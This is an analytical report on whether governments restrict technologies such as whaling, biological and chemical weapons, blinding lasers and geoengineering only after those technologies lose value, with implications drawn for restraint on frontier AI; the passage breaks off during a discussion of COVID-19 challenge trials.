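# Restraint adopted only after a technology had lost its economic or military value

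## What it means for restraint to follow a loss of value

Restraint is a decision by a state or firm not to develop, keep or use a technology when it could do so. It may be unilateral, as when one government closes a weapons programme on its own, or agreed, as when many governments sign a treaty. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many examples, from weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft to most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered. Some of the delays he lists are not strictly restraint, because nobody decided anything. For example, the flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it before.

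People disagree about why governments hold back. On the value-first view, restraint follows a loss of value and seldom occurs without one, because governments ban a thing once they lose little by doing so. Messinger and Trembath make this claim about whaling in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, writing that "it was technology that enabled successful regulation, not the other way around". In 1992 the strategist Colin Gray made a related argument about weapons, which the arms control researcher Sibylle Bauer summarizes as the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Gray's argument is more about hostility than hardware, since countries need their weapons less once they are no longer enemies, but it similarly implies that they reach agreement when little depends on it.

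The opposing position, the restraint-despite-value view, is that fear, norms, politics or reciprocity can lead to restrictions on a technology that is still useful. Reciprocity means holding back because rivals do, and because they would respond to a breach with one of their own. If the value-first view is right, governments are unlikely to firmly restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, while it is still valuable.

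Three cases recur in the argument.

- **Commercial whaling.** In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that sets catch limits, adopted the *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* that put all commercial limits at zero from the 1985/86 season on the high seas and the 1986 season on the coasts. By then other oils had taken over most of the uses of whale oil, and many kinds of whale had become scarce.
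- **Biological weapons.** In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States, which went on to destroy its stockpile. The country kept its nuclear weapons, and with them another means of deterring an attack.
- **Blinding lasers.** In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet come to depend on such a weapon, and the protocol left alone the lasers that armies use to find ranges and mark targets.

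The value-first view looks plausible at first in all three cases, but whether it holds up depends on what "value" means. The useful notion is net value, which is what an actor would lose by giving the technology up. It equals the technology's usefulness, minus that of the best permitted substitute, minus the danger the technology poses to its owner. A substitute is another means of getting the same result, such as vegetable oil for whale oil. Net value therefore depends on which substitutes are permitted. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind only temporarily, and so can get much of the same effect on a battlefield. If the protocol had also forbidden dazzlers, an army would have lost more by giving up blinding lasers.

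### Five situations that look alike

A technology can be worth little to its owner for quite different reasons, and writers on restraint often run them together.

The most familiar way for a technology to lose value is obsolescence, a fall in its net value because something better or cheaper has replaced it. Messinger and Trembath report that American lighthouses switched from sperm whale oil to lard oil in 1862, though sperm oil burned as well as it had before. The sociologist Richard York, in a 2017 paper quoted by The New Republic, notes that fossil fuels were instrumental in developing modern whaling techniques. Petroleum therefore removed one market for whales but made them easier to hunt for others, so obsolescence has to be judged separately for each use.

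A technology is redundant when it still works but adds little to what its owner already has, even if nothing new has come along. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the American biological weapons programme had just reached fruition, after 25 years of effort, when Nixon ended it. If those weapons were redundant, it was not because they had failed. Redundancy also depends on the owner, since a state without nuclear weapons might have thought the same arsenal well worth keeping. Redundancy may therefore explain one country's decision but not why others followed.

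When a resource is exhausted, the technology works as well as before but has less to work on. A fleet with fast ships and explosive harpoons earns little from an ocean with few whales. No substitute is involved, and the technology can regain its value if the stock recovers. The whaling amendment allowed for that by keeping the zero catch limits under review and requiring the Commission to assess their effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits.

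Other technologies never proved useful, so they had little value to lose. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon succeeded where the military value of putting weapons there was low and the line between what was allowed and what was banned was clear. Blinding lasers are better described as unproven than useless. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) records that a few states were interested in them, and that in 1995 a Chinese company was marketing one portable model while an American one was due for manufacture. A state that forgoes an unproven weapon gives up something that might prove valuable, which some states will be reluctant to do.

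Lastly, a technology may be too dangerous to its owner. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet that still worked as a saw, after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers found carrying it (repeated by Scharre and Lamberth). The danger can also lie in the technology itself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race for a powerful military technology that may cause a disaster for every state, where each competitor trades safety against performance. Danger to the owner differs from what Scharre and Lamberth call "horribleness", chiefly meaning cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to stability or the social order. A government that drops a weapon out of disgust at what it does to other people gives up something still of value to it.

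In hindsight, people blur these distinctions, mostly by applying the label "never proved useful" to cases that belong elsewhere. Maas warns in the Verfassungsblog essay that when a state declines a promising technology because of its risks, its cost or moral scruples, later observers tend to conclude that the technology could never have worked and that the state knew this. He concedes that the label is sometimes correct, and that the exact reasons for a decision can be hard to recover.

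### Three tests

Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did the technology's value fall before the restriction?
2. Did the fall cause the restriction?
3. Would the restriction have come without the fall?

Dates alone are not quite enough to establish whether restraint followed a loss of value. Restrictions have several dates (the whaling vote came in 1982 and the zero limits some three years later), and a technology can lose its value for one user long before another. If manufacturers expect a ban, they will also look for a substitute early, and the ban will reduce the old product's value before it takes effect. Ed Conway, an economics journalist, holds that bans prompted industry to replace sperm whale oil. Messinger and Trembath, replying to him, hold that the replacements came first and made the bans possible. A chronology will not settle that dispute unless it includes what the firms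 expected.

Evidence about whether loss of value caused the restraint can come from what officials wrote while they were deciding and from who resisted. If loss of value drives restriction, the states for which the technology is still worth most should hold out longest. The laser negotiations partly support this prediction. Doswald-Beck traces the early opposition to the few states interested in such weapons. Yet the United States dropped its objection in September 1995, the same year its own model was due for production, which fits the prediction less well.

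The hardest question is whether a restriction would have been adopted if the technology had kept its value. Most technologies that lose their value disappear without a ban; no treaty forbids the wooden ship of the line, for example. A fall in value is therefore not enough to produce a restriction. Somebody must want the restriction for another reason, and the fall at most removes the resistance to it. The value-first view can sensibly claim that restrictions seldom pass unless value has fallen, which can be tested by looking for restrictions that passed while the technology kept its value. Where public pressure alone would have carried a ban, a fall in value may have helped bring it about without changing the outcome.

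### A simple condition

The reasoning so far fits into one inequality. It is an original illustration and comes from no source; the letters stand for quantities that nobody has measured. Let *g* be the technology's usefulness to an actor, *s* the usefulness of the best permitted substitute and *d* the danger to the owner. Let *h* be what the actor gains when its rivals hold back, *r* the political gain from restraint, at home or abroad, and *c* the cost of cheating and verification. Then:

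Net value = *g* − *s* − *d*

Mutual restraint pays when *g* − *s* − *d* < *h* + *r* − *c*

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to curb military competition without losing the civilian benefits. If a restriction cannot separate civilian from military uses, *g* has to include both. The term *h* depends on how rivals respond. Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare was in force among them, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if another power broke it, and Scharre and Lamberth regard fear of such a response as the main restraint on armies in wartime. The term *c* covers both the harm a cheating rival could do and the burden of detecting the cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify monitoring as the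 main obstacle to arms control, because inspection must reveal enough to assure compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security.

The danger from one's own technology belongs in *d*, and the danger from a rival's belongs in *h* because the rival's restraint removes it. A technology that could cause a disaster for everyone, like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues model, raises both terms.

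Here is the condition with invented numbers.

| Situation | *g* | *s* | *d* | Net value | *h* | *r* | *c* | *h* + *r* − *c* | Does mutual restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| A much better substitute | 10 | **8** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Much greater danger to the owner | 10 | 2 | **6** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
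| Rivals' restraint worth more, and free to verify | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | **7** | 1 | **0** | 8 | Yes |

At the starting point the actor would give up 7 to gain 3, and declines. A substitute worth 8 brings the net value down to 1, and restraint pays. This is obsolescence, and it is the only change in the table that is. (Redundancy would look the same on paper, except that *s* might have stood at 8 all along. Exhaustion would work through *g*: at *g* = 5 the net value is 2, again below 3.)

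When the danger rises to 6, restraint is also the better choice, at 2 against 3, though the technology is as useful as before and nothing has replaced it. A defender of the value-first view might claim this case because the technology's net value has fallen, but that means counting fear of one's own weapon as a loss of value. The view would then include much of what its opponents say about fear, and it would no longer imply that a technology must be outclassed before governments will restrict it. In the last row, net value stays at 7, and restraint is the better choice because rivals' restraint has become worth 7 and verification costs nothing. The value-first view holds that such cases are rare.

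The condition has to hold for each party's own numbers. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, makes the same point, that states can negotiate without trusting each other but have little basis for doing so unless all of them see a benefit. If one state has the substitute worth 8 and its rival does not, the rival is still at 7 against 3 and refuses, so the first state can no longer count on *h*.

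A state that renounces a technology alone receives no promise in return, and its rivals may carry on as before. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, goes further and argues that America's adversaries do not reciprocate one-sided restraint, citing the long American halt in nuclear testing as one example. Dodge is a severe critic of arms control, and the example is open to argument, since Russia and China signed the same test ban as the United States in 1996. The condition requires only that a state acting alone cannot rely on its rivals to follow. With no agreement to police, *c* mostly disappears as well, and the condition becomes roughly *g* − *s* − *d* < *r*.

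That requirement is much stricter. With *r* = 1, none of the changes in the table would lead the actor to give the technology up alone, because the net values are 1, 2 and 7, and none is below 1. The substitute would have to be worth more than 8, or the political gain would have to grow. A lone renunciation therefore suggests either that the owner had very little to lose or that the politics were unusually favourable. It doesn't prove this, because *h* need not fall to zero. A government may hope that its example will lead to a treaty, and rivals sometimes hold back together without a signed agreement, as Scharre and Lamberth say the United States and the Soviet Union did with anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs.

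## The view that states give up only what they no longer need

Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* that the more motivated countries are to fight one another, the less interest they have in significant limits on arms. He called this the arms control paradox. The book's jacket uses a phrase from the columnist George Will to state Gray's conclusion that agreements must be "either impossible or unimportant". The argument has four steps.

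1. Countries arm because of their quarrels and ambitions; the weapons do not create the quarrels.
2. Limits on arms are most needed when those quarrels could lead to war.
3. When war looks likely, each side expects to need its weapons and doubts the other's word, so neither accepts limits that would make a difference.
4. When war looks unlikely, both sides accept limits readily, but they would hardly have used the weapons on each other anyway.

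Gray defended the first step in 1993, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms*. In 455 the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian banned the export of weapons to the barbarians, and Gray thought this was no doubt only an inconvenience to them. He said the same of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all but five members promise not to have nuclear weapons, and of a 1987 arrangement to slow the spread of missiles. The treaty has done better than Gray's comparison suggests. Scharre and Lamberth note that many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed countries within a few decades, and there are nine. The foreword to Dodge's study, from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), still applies Gray's argument to America's present adversaries, and regards their hostile political goals as the main reason they arm.

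Gray used the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the strategic nuclear arms talks that began in 1969 as evidence. He concluded that these negotiations had only reflected the state of relations between the parties. Christopher Ford, who had until recently been the most senior American official for arms control, gives some details that fit this conclusion in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021). By 1936 Japan had walked out of the naval talks and Italy refused to sign, so the last limits bound only powers that no longer much feared one another. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia eliminated nuclear weapons that easier relations had made surplus, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 only recorded further cuts that each had already decided to make for its own reasons.

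Peace can make weapons redundant even without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Japan all but gave up firearms after 1603, when Tokugawa Ieyasu ended a long period of feudal war. His government never outlawed guns. It paid gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made guns, and for two centuries it ordered only a few hundred small guns every other year. Firearms declined partly because the samurai were attached to the sword and partly because they had no one to fight.

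The weak step in the paradox is the claim that hostile countries will refuse any limit that matters. Hostility does raise the usefulness of a country's own weapons (*g* in the earlier inequality) and the harm from being cheated (*c*). But it also raises the value of the rival's restraint (*h*), because restraint matters more from a dangerous rival than from a friendly one. Gray's conclusion follows only if *g* and *c* rise faster than *h*. In the invented example, the actor at first declines restraint because it would give up 7 to gain 3. If tension adds 2 to *g* and 7 to *h*, the actor gives up 9 to gain 10, so restraint becomes worthwhile only after tension rises.

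Some real agreements appear to fit this view. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, still rivals, limited their missile defences and froze the number of their land-based missile launchers. In 1922 the leading naval powers capped their battleships to avoid an expensive arms race, with Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. But battleships were hardly redundant then, and naval limits lasted 14 years. An arms race also costs money even if war never comes, so a limit may be worth having when war is unlikely. Bauer gives Gray a different reply, arguing that arms control remains useful perhaps because its role has widened to include transparency and the exchange of information.

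### Effective weapons resist regulation

Lawyers have reached a similar position by looking at the weapons themselves. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) quotes the writer M. W. Royse, who held in 1928 that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". His evidence came from the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, which drew up rules of war. The delegates kept high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes. They condemned expanding bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and attacks from free balloons, which he thought useless.

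In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve officer, tries to say more exactly which weapons states will agree to regulate. He surveys the legal history of weapons from poison to nuclear arms and identifies six properties that affect whether states agree.

| Property | How it affects regulation | Example |
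|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Effective weapons resist it | Nuclear weapons |
| Novelty | Mixed record | States accepted early limits on gas but resisted limits on submarines |
| Deployment | Weapons not yet in service tolerate it somewhat; widely deployed ones resist a ban for a long time | Blinding lasers; landmines |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons resist it if field hospitals can treat the wounds | Bullets resist; fragments that X-rays cannot detect do not |
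| Disruptiveness | Weapons that upset the military or social order resist it | The crossbow, which the Church banned without effect in 1139 |
| Notoriety | Weapons that the public abhors tolerate it | Landmines |

Watts writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important of the six, and he distinguishes two forms of it. Some weapons let forces reach enemies they previously could not. Incendiaries, for example, can reach defenders inside fortifications, and they remain lawful against soldiers despite the suffering they cause. Other weapons can win a battle or a war outright, as nuclear weapons arguably did against Japan. In his account, chemical weapons did not prove able to win the First World War, and states soon agreed to restrict them.

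The scheme is loose, as Watts largely concedes. Politics, culture and religion may matter more than the weapon's properties, and a weapon can be resistant to a ban but tolerant of limits on its use. The properties can also conflict. Blinding lasers count as resistant under novelty, because the protocol took a long effort, and as tolerant under deployment, because no army had them in service. Because the scheme has six properties and no fixed weights, it can easily be made to explain almost any outcome after the fact.

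Rebecca Crootof, then a legal researcher at Yale, asked a narrower question: what makes a ban succeed, in the sense that states enact it and it limits use? She reviewed nine weapons and methods of war, among them crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines and landmines, and found eight factors that seem to help:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- It is inherently indiscriminate.
- It is ineffective.
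- Other means can achieve the same military objective.
- The ban is clear and narrow.
- Earlier rules already cover the weapon or something like it.
- The public and campaigning groups are engaged.
- Enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth read Watts and Crootof as agreeing that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. This is a fair reading of Watts, but Crootof says in a footnote that she does not discuss the relative weight of her factors, and she calls state commitment the best indicator of success. Commitment is a good indicator because a ban consists largely of states committing themselves to it, so it does not explain why they agreed.

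Her history of failed bans supports the value-first view more than any ranking would. She finds that most failed bans covered extremely effective weapons at a time when nothing else could do the same job. In the inequality, *g* was high and *s* was low, so net value was high. She also lists exceptions. States have largely kept to the ban on chemical weapons, even though these proved useful in many situations. In 2014 the United States promised to stop producing or acquiring antipersonnel mines while still maintaining that they had military value.

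### The catalogue of attempts

Scharre and Lamberth built on both lawyers' work in a much broader study. They sort the influences on arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horribleness, and feasibility on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it, check on one another and include every state that matters. They also wrote case studies and catalogued 44 attempts at control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to this century's nuclear treaties. Each entry records the kind of control, its motive, whether it was legally binding and whether it succeeded in restraining states. They judged 24 of the attempts wholly or mostly successful. The others failed, lapsed, had mixed results or left too little evidence to judge.

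Their main finding about military value is that "most successful bans are against weapons that are not particularly effective", but they call it oversimplified to conclude that no useful weapon can be banned.

Scharre and Lamberth compare nuclear with chemical weapons to show how military value affects restraint. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, kill more civilians and do lasting damage to the environment. If states gave up the most horrific weapons first, they would have given up nuclear weapons before chemical ones. Yet most states have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers keep arsenals that offer them a decisive advantage. This is good evidence against the idea that states ban whatever is most terrible, but weaker evidence that they ban only what is useless, because Scharre and Lamberth believe that chemical weapons have real battlefield uses.

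The treaties on remote places offer a closer test. Weapons in Antarctica or on the moon would have had little value, which helps to explain why the bans on them held, but critics could reply that nobody was giving anything up. In the negotiations for the Seabed Treaty of 1971, the Soviet Union wanted to demilitarise the seabed completely. The United States considered its ocean-floor sensors for detecting submarines essential, and proposed to restrict only nuclear weapons. Nuclear installations on the seabed would have been large and hard to hide, and submarines could already carry missiles under the sea. The United States agreed to give up these installations, for which it had little use, but refused to give up the sensors it needed. The final treaty banned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone and did not restrict the sensors.

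The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 follows a similar pattern. It bans weapons of every kind from the moon, but in the rest of space, where armies had more to gain, it bans only weapons of mass destruction.

### Inferring uselessness from the ban

The view that states give up only what they no longer need becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that states agreed to ban it. Any successful ban would then confirm the view. Hindsight, which Maas warns about, makes this mistake easy to make.

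Royse listed expanding bullets among the inefficient weapons that the Hague delegates were happy to condemn. Scharre and Lamberth point out that police forces and hunters prefer these bullets because they are much better at stopping whatever they hit and less likely to pass through and injure a bystander. Soldiers may have different needs from policemen, but Royse's ranking would have been less clear-cut if he had considered how the bullets performed.

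Watts comes close to the same circular reasoning when he suggests that the bans on chemical and biological weapons may reflect their ineffectiveness as much as the suffering they cause. But he has separate reasons for thinking them ineffective: they act slowly, are expensive and can blow back on the army that releases them. An argument based on such reasons is not circular, though it may be wrong about the weapon.

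The catalogue is harder to defend because it has no column for military value. Scharre and Lamberth discuss value in their case studies, but they wrote those knowing how each ban had turned out. Readers can therefore see which controls they think succeeded but cannot check how useful each weapon was. Their finding may well be right, but it rests on informed judgement rather than a measurement of each weapon's value.

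A fairer test would rate each weapon on evidence from before the ban, such as budgets, production orders, the number in service and what officers said about it. Of Watts's six properties, deployment comes closest to this because one can count weapons in service. He reports that the states that had invested most heavily in landmines and cluster munitions, particularly the United States, Russia and China, have been especially resistant to banning them. The investment came before the refusal, so this evidence for the value-first view does not depend on hindsight. It also shows that a weapon's value can determine which states join a ban without preventing the ban.

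### Which cases get counted

People arguing about bans can reach almost any conclusion by choosing their examples. *Resistance is Not Futile* (2013), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, criticizes an editorial in which Bloomberg's editors claimed that bans on specific weapons had almost never been effective. The editors cited military aircraft and submarines, both highly useful. Crootof notes that campaigners for new bans tend to cite chemical weapons and blinding lasers instead.

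A long catalogue reduces this problem but does not remove it. Scharre and Lamberth include only controls that somebody attempted, and even if most successful bans on such a list concern weak weapons, it does not follow that weakness makes a ban succeed. Suppose diplomats attempt 40 bans, 30 on weak weapons and 10 on powerful ones, and half of each group succeed. Then 15 of the 20 successful bans concern weak weapons, even though a weapon's value had no effect on whether a ban succeeded. To test the value-first view, one would have to compare success rates for weak and powerful weapons, which requires knowing the value of the weapons in the failed attempts as well.

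The omissions could also make the value-first view look weaker than it is. Diplomats have little reason to propose a ban that every major power is certain to reject. If a weapon is so valuable that nobody proposes a treaty, its value has prevented the restriction, but the case never enters the catalogue.

The total also depends on how one divides the entries. Antarctica, the moon, the rest of space and the seabed count as four separate successes, all in places where few governments had urgent plans for weapons. The entries are not independent, either. Scharre and Lamberth stress that successful controls build on earlier ones, and they trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient rules against poison. Several successes may therefore owe more to one old taboo than to separate judgements about military value.

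### What would refute the view

The value-first view holds that states seldom restrict a technology that is still valuable, so refuting it would take repeated exceptions, not just one. For each exception, evidence from before the decision would have to show that the technology was valuable to the state giving it up and that no permitted substitute served the same purpose. The restriction would also have to hold at a time when breaking it would have benefited the state.

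Scharre and Lamberth offer some possible counterexamples. They count the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and the use of the environment as a weapon as successes, and say that the last two would undoubtedly have military value. They also think those two bans have held partly because they are so narrow. A defender of the value-first view can build on this by pointing out that armies may still use ordinary bullets instead of expanding ones and dazzlers instead of blinding lasers. This reply is reasonable as long as the defender can name the substitute and show that it works nearly as well, but a substitute for environmental weapons is harder to name. If the defender insists that one must exist because the ban would otherwise have failed, the argument is circular again.

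Gray's paradox has to be tested differently, by looking for an agreement between enemies that changed what they would otherwise have built. The 1972 agreements seem to be an example. Gray's supporters could answer that relations between Washington and Moscow had already improved, but they would need evidence other than the agreements themselves, such as military spending or the number of crises. If signing a treaty were enough to prove that the parties were no longer really enemies, no treaty could count against the paradox.

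Forecasts avoid these difficulties because the forecaster has to rate the weapon before knowing the outcome. Crootof and Watts both made forecasts about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Crootof argued in 2015 that states already had such weapons in service and that some had unique capabilities. Of the eight factors she considered, only the strength of the public campaign favoured a ban, and she judged that a ban was unlikely to succeed. In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts found signs pointing both ways but also expected resistance to a ban to prevail in the near future, largely because it was uncertain how effective the weapons would be. Watts thus expected states to resist banning a potentially useful weapon before anyone knew whether it was useful. Both forecasts would be wrong if the main military powers accepted a broad ban and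 kept to it while the weapons still gave them an advantage that nothing else could.

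## The view that useful technologies can also be restricted

Defenders of the view that useful technologies can also be restricted need to identify cases in which owners held back a technology that was still worth having, and explain why. They offer several explanations. An army may leave a useful weapon in store because the enemy has the same one. Officials may refuse to allow a technology if they would get none of the benefit and most of the blame for an accident. A treaty can also lower a technology's value, because once governments announce that a product must go, someone can make money by replacing it. The loss of value then follows the restriction, contrary to the view that restraint comes only after a technology has lost its value.

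### Why armies have mostly left gas alone

Both camps cite chemical weapons as evidence. Scharre and Lamberth argue that if military value were all that mattered, far more states would use gas. The threat of gas hampers even an enemy with good masks, because masked soldiers breathe with difficulty, notice less around them and shoot less accurately. According to Scharre and Lamberth, most states forgo this advantage because of the suffering gas causes and because the enemy would retaliate with gas.

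The pattern of use supports them. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but used hardly any on the battlefield, even in a war that devastated whole cities. Japan used small amounts against China, which had no gas to retaliate with. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria later gassed people who could not retaliate either.

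In *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay on his blog ACOUP, the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that gas does little for a modern army. A good gas mask with filters costs about $270 and a full protective suit a little less, against perhaps $700 for the soldier's rifle. This equipment can make an enemy's huge stock of gas almost useless, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Killing many people in the open also takes enormous quantities of gas. When a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed 12 people. And some agents linger, which hampers an attacker who wants to advance quickly over the same ground.

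Devereaux does think gas is worth using when two weak armies fight each other. Following the political scientist Stephen Biddle, he distinguishes armies that can manoeuvre quickly, with junior officers free to make decisions, from armies that cannot and so fall back on trenches and sieges. Armies of the second kind often lack masks, training and better weapons. Iraq turned to gas in the 1980s to stop massed Iranian infantry, and Assad's alternative to gas was barrels packed with explosives and scrap. Devereaux calls this a question of "value-against-replacement", which is close to what this report calls net value.

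The Second World War does not show which explanation is right, because both predict that well-equipped powers would not gas each other. Scharre and Lamberth's own history of the period supports much of Devereaux's argument. They write that gas would have made the war more horrible without adding any significant military advantage. They think countries knew this by the Second World War but not in the First, when gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the dead. Britain's plans for a German invasion offer similar support. Britain meant to use explosive bombs against troops landing on the beaches and to keep gas for ports under German occupation, where the dockworkers would have no protection.

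States' decisions about their stockpiles are more revealing. A government that deters chemical attacks by threatening to respond in kind needs chemical weapons of its own, and the United States kept its chemical weapons in 1969 when it gave up its biological ones. Yet the United States and Russia later agreed to destroy their chemical weapons while refusing to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Devereaux infers that they expected to need mines and cluster munitions but not chemical weapons. This is probably the best evidence for his view, but it is not conclusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections, and a state that can check on its rivals has less need of a stockpile to deter them. Both countries also kept nuclear weapons, which could deter a chemical attack.

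The Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88 also fits poorly with the reciprocity explanation. Scharre and Lamberth report that both sides used gas extensively. If so, the prospect of retaliation did not restrain them in a static war, the kind in which Devereaux would expect gas to be worth using.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been a harder test of both explanations since 2022. Dutch and German intelligence concluded in 2025 that Russian forces were routinely using tear gas, and more dangerous agents such as chloropicrin, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of cover and kill them with conventional weapons, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025). Russia belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans tear gas in war but lets police use it on rioters.

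Most of the figures come from Ukraine, which had counted more than 14,000 cases by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Independent confirmation covers much less. Laboratories approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, found the tear gas CS in samples from a trench where, Ukraine says, a Russian drone had dropped a grenade in September 2024. Russia denies using illegal munitions, and its envoy accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin and riot-control agents itself in TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

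If the Ukrainian figures are roughly right, gas kills very few people directly. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW reported three deaths in more than 6,900 cases up to February 2025. But that count excludes soldiers who ran from a gassed trench and died from a bullet or a shell. Devereaux compares a ton of gas with a ton of high explosive, as though a commander had to choose between them. In Ukraine, gas apparently makes explosives more effective. This is much closer to what Scharre and Lamberth say about masks.

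Devereaux's argument still partly holds, because his essay explicitly excludes non-lethal agents and he would expect gas to be more useful to armies stuck in trenches. The war is stronger evidence against the idea that stigma and reciprocity restrain the use of gas, since a member of the treaty appears to be using a banned weapon and continuing to use it while denying it. *Over 13,300 cases of russia’s use of chemical agents on the battlefield*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the use as mostly episodic in 2023 and much more intense from 2024. The front was already largely static in 2023, so a rise in the military value of gas does not obviously explain the change. Russian commanders may have learned that they faced few consequences for using it.

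The taboo against chemical weapons may partly survive. Ukraine's delegation to the OPCW says the munitions Ukraine has identified are riot-control grenades, although the great majority remain unidentified. Unless those held something much worse, Russia has stayed well short of what a chemical arsenal can do. Gas seems to have modest value to a strong army and rather more in a trench war. Fear and stigma may well be enough to keep a weapon of modest value out of use, but this case does not show that they could do the same for a weapon that wins wars.

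### Valuable technologies that nobody pursued

Restraint despite value is hard to identify in weapons, because armies rarely publish what a weapon is worth to them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked mainly at civilian technologies, whose value it could at least try to estimate. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then picked promising ones to study. They have investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them with very rough values.

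| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards had more to fear from a mistake than to gain from a success |

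These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the group's own pages do not always agree. Rick Korzekwa summarized the three studies in 2023 in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He says restrictions on nuclear power sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year, which is above the range in the table.

Korzekwa credits restraint mostly to social norms, particularly where they support enforceable regulations. A company that built a nuclear plant in violation of safety rules would be fined, and almost nobody would still regard it as a legitimate business. He remarks that an oil executive who paid to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, in order to protect his company, would sound like a Bond villain.

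The norm against geoengineering worked earlier, inside the scientific community, where for decades few people would study the subject. A norm of this kind can stop research that might be worth trillions, but one respected scientist can undo much of its effect. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

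Because AI Impacts looked for temptations that people had resisted, its three cases cannot show how often people give in. Korzekwa says the biggest reason for doubt is that, although the benefits were huge for society, it is unclear who could have captured them. A country that cooled the planet would share the gain with every other country, so the temptation it faced might be closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The earlier inequality includes only what a technology is worth to the actor that gives it up, so a technology can be worth trillions to the world and still have a low *g* for everyone in a position to use it. Korzekwa adds that he writes with more confidence than he feels. He is not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering yet, because warming has not yet become very costly, but he finds the lack of research harder to explain.

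### Human challenge trials

AI Impacts shows more of its calculations for vaccines than for its other cases. An ordinary late-stage vaccine trial gives thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then waits for enough of them to catch the disease naturally. A human challenge trial produces results sooner by deliberately infecting a smaller group of volunteers. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. They argued that every week of delay would lead to many thousands of deaths, and that the trials would respect the rights of volunteers who understood the risk. About 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part. According to AI Impacts, only one COVID-19 challenge trial took place, after regulators had already approved several vaccines.

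In AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates what the delay cost.

1. He supposes that researchers could have finished all the preparation by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials. A challenge trial takes two months and those trials took four, so it would have saved two months.
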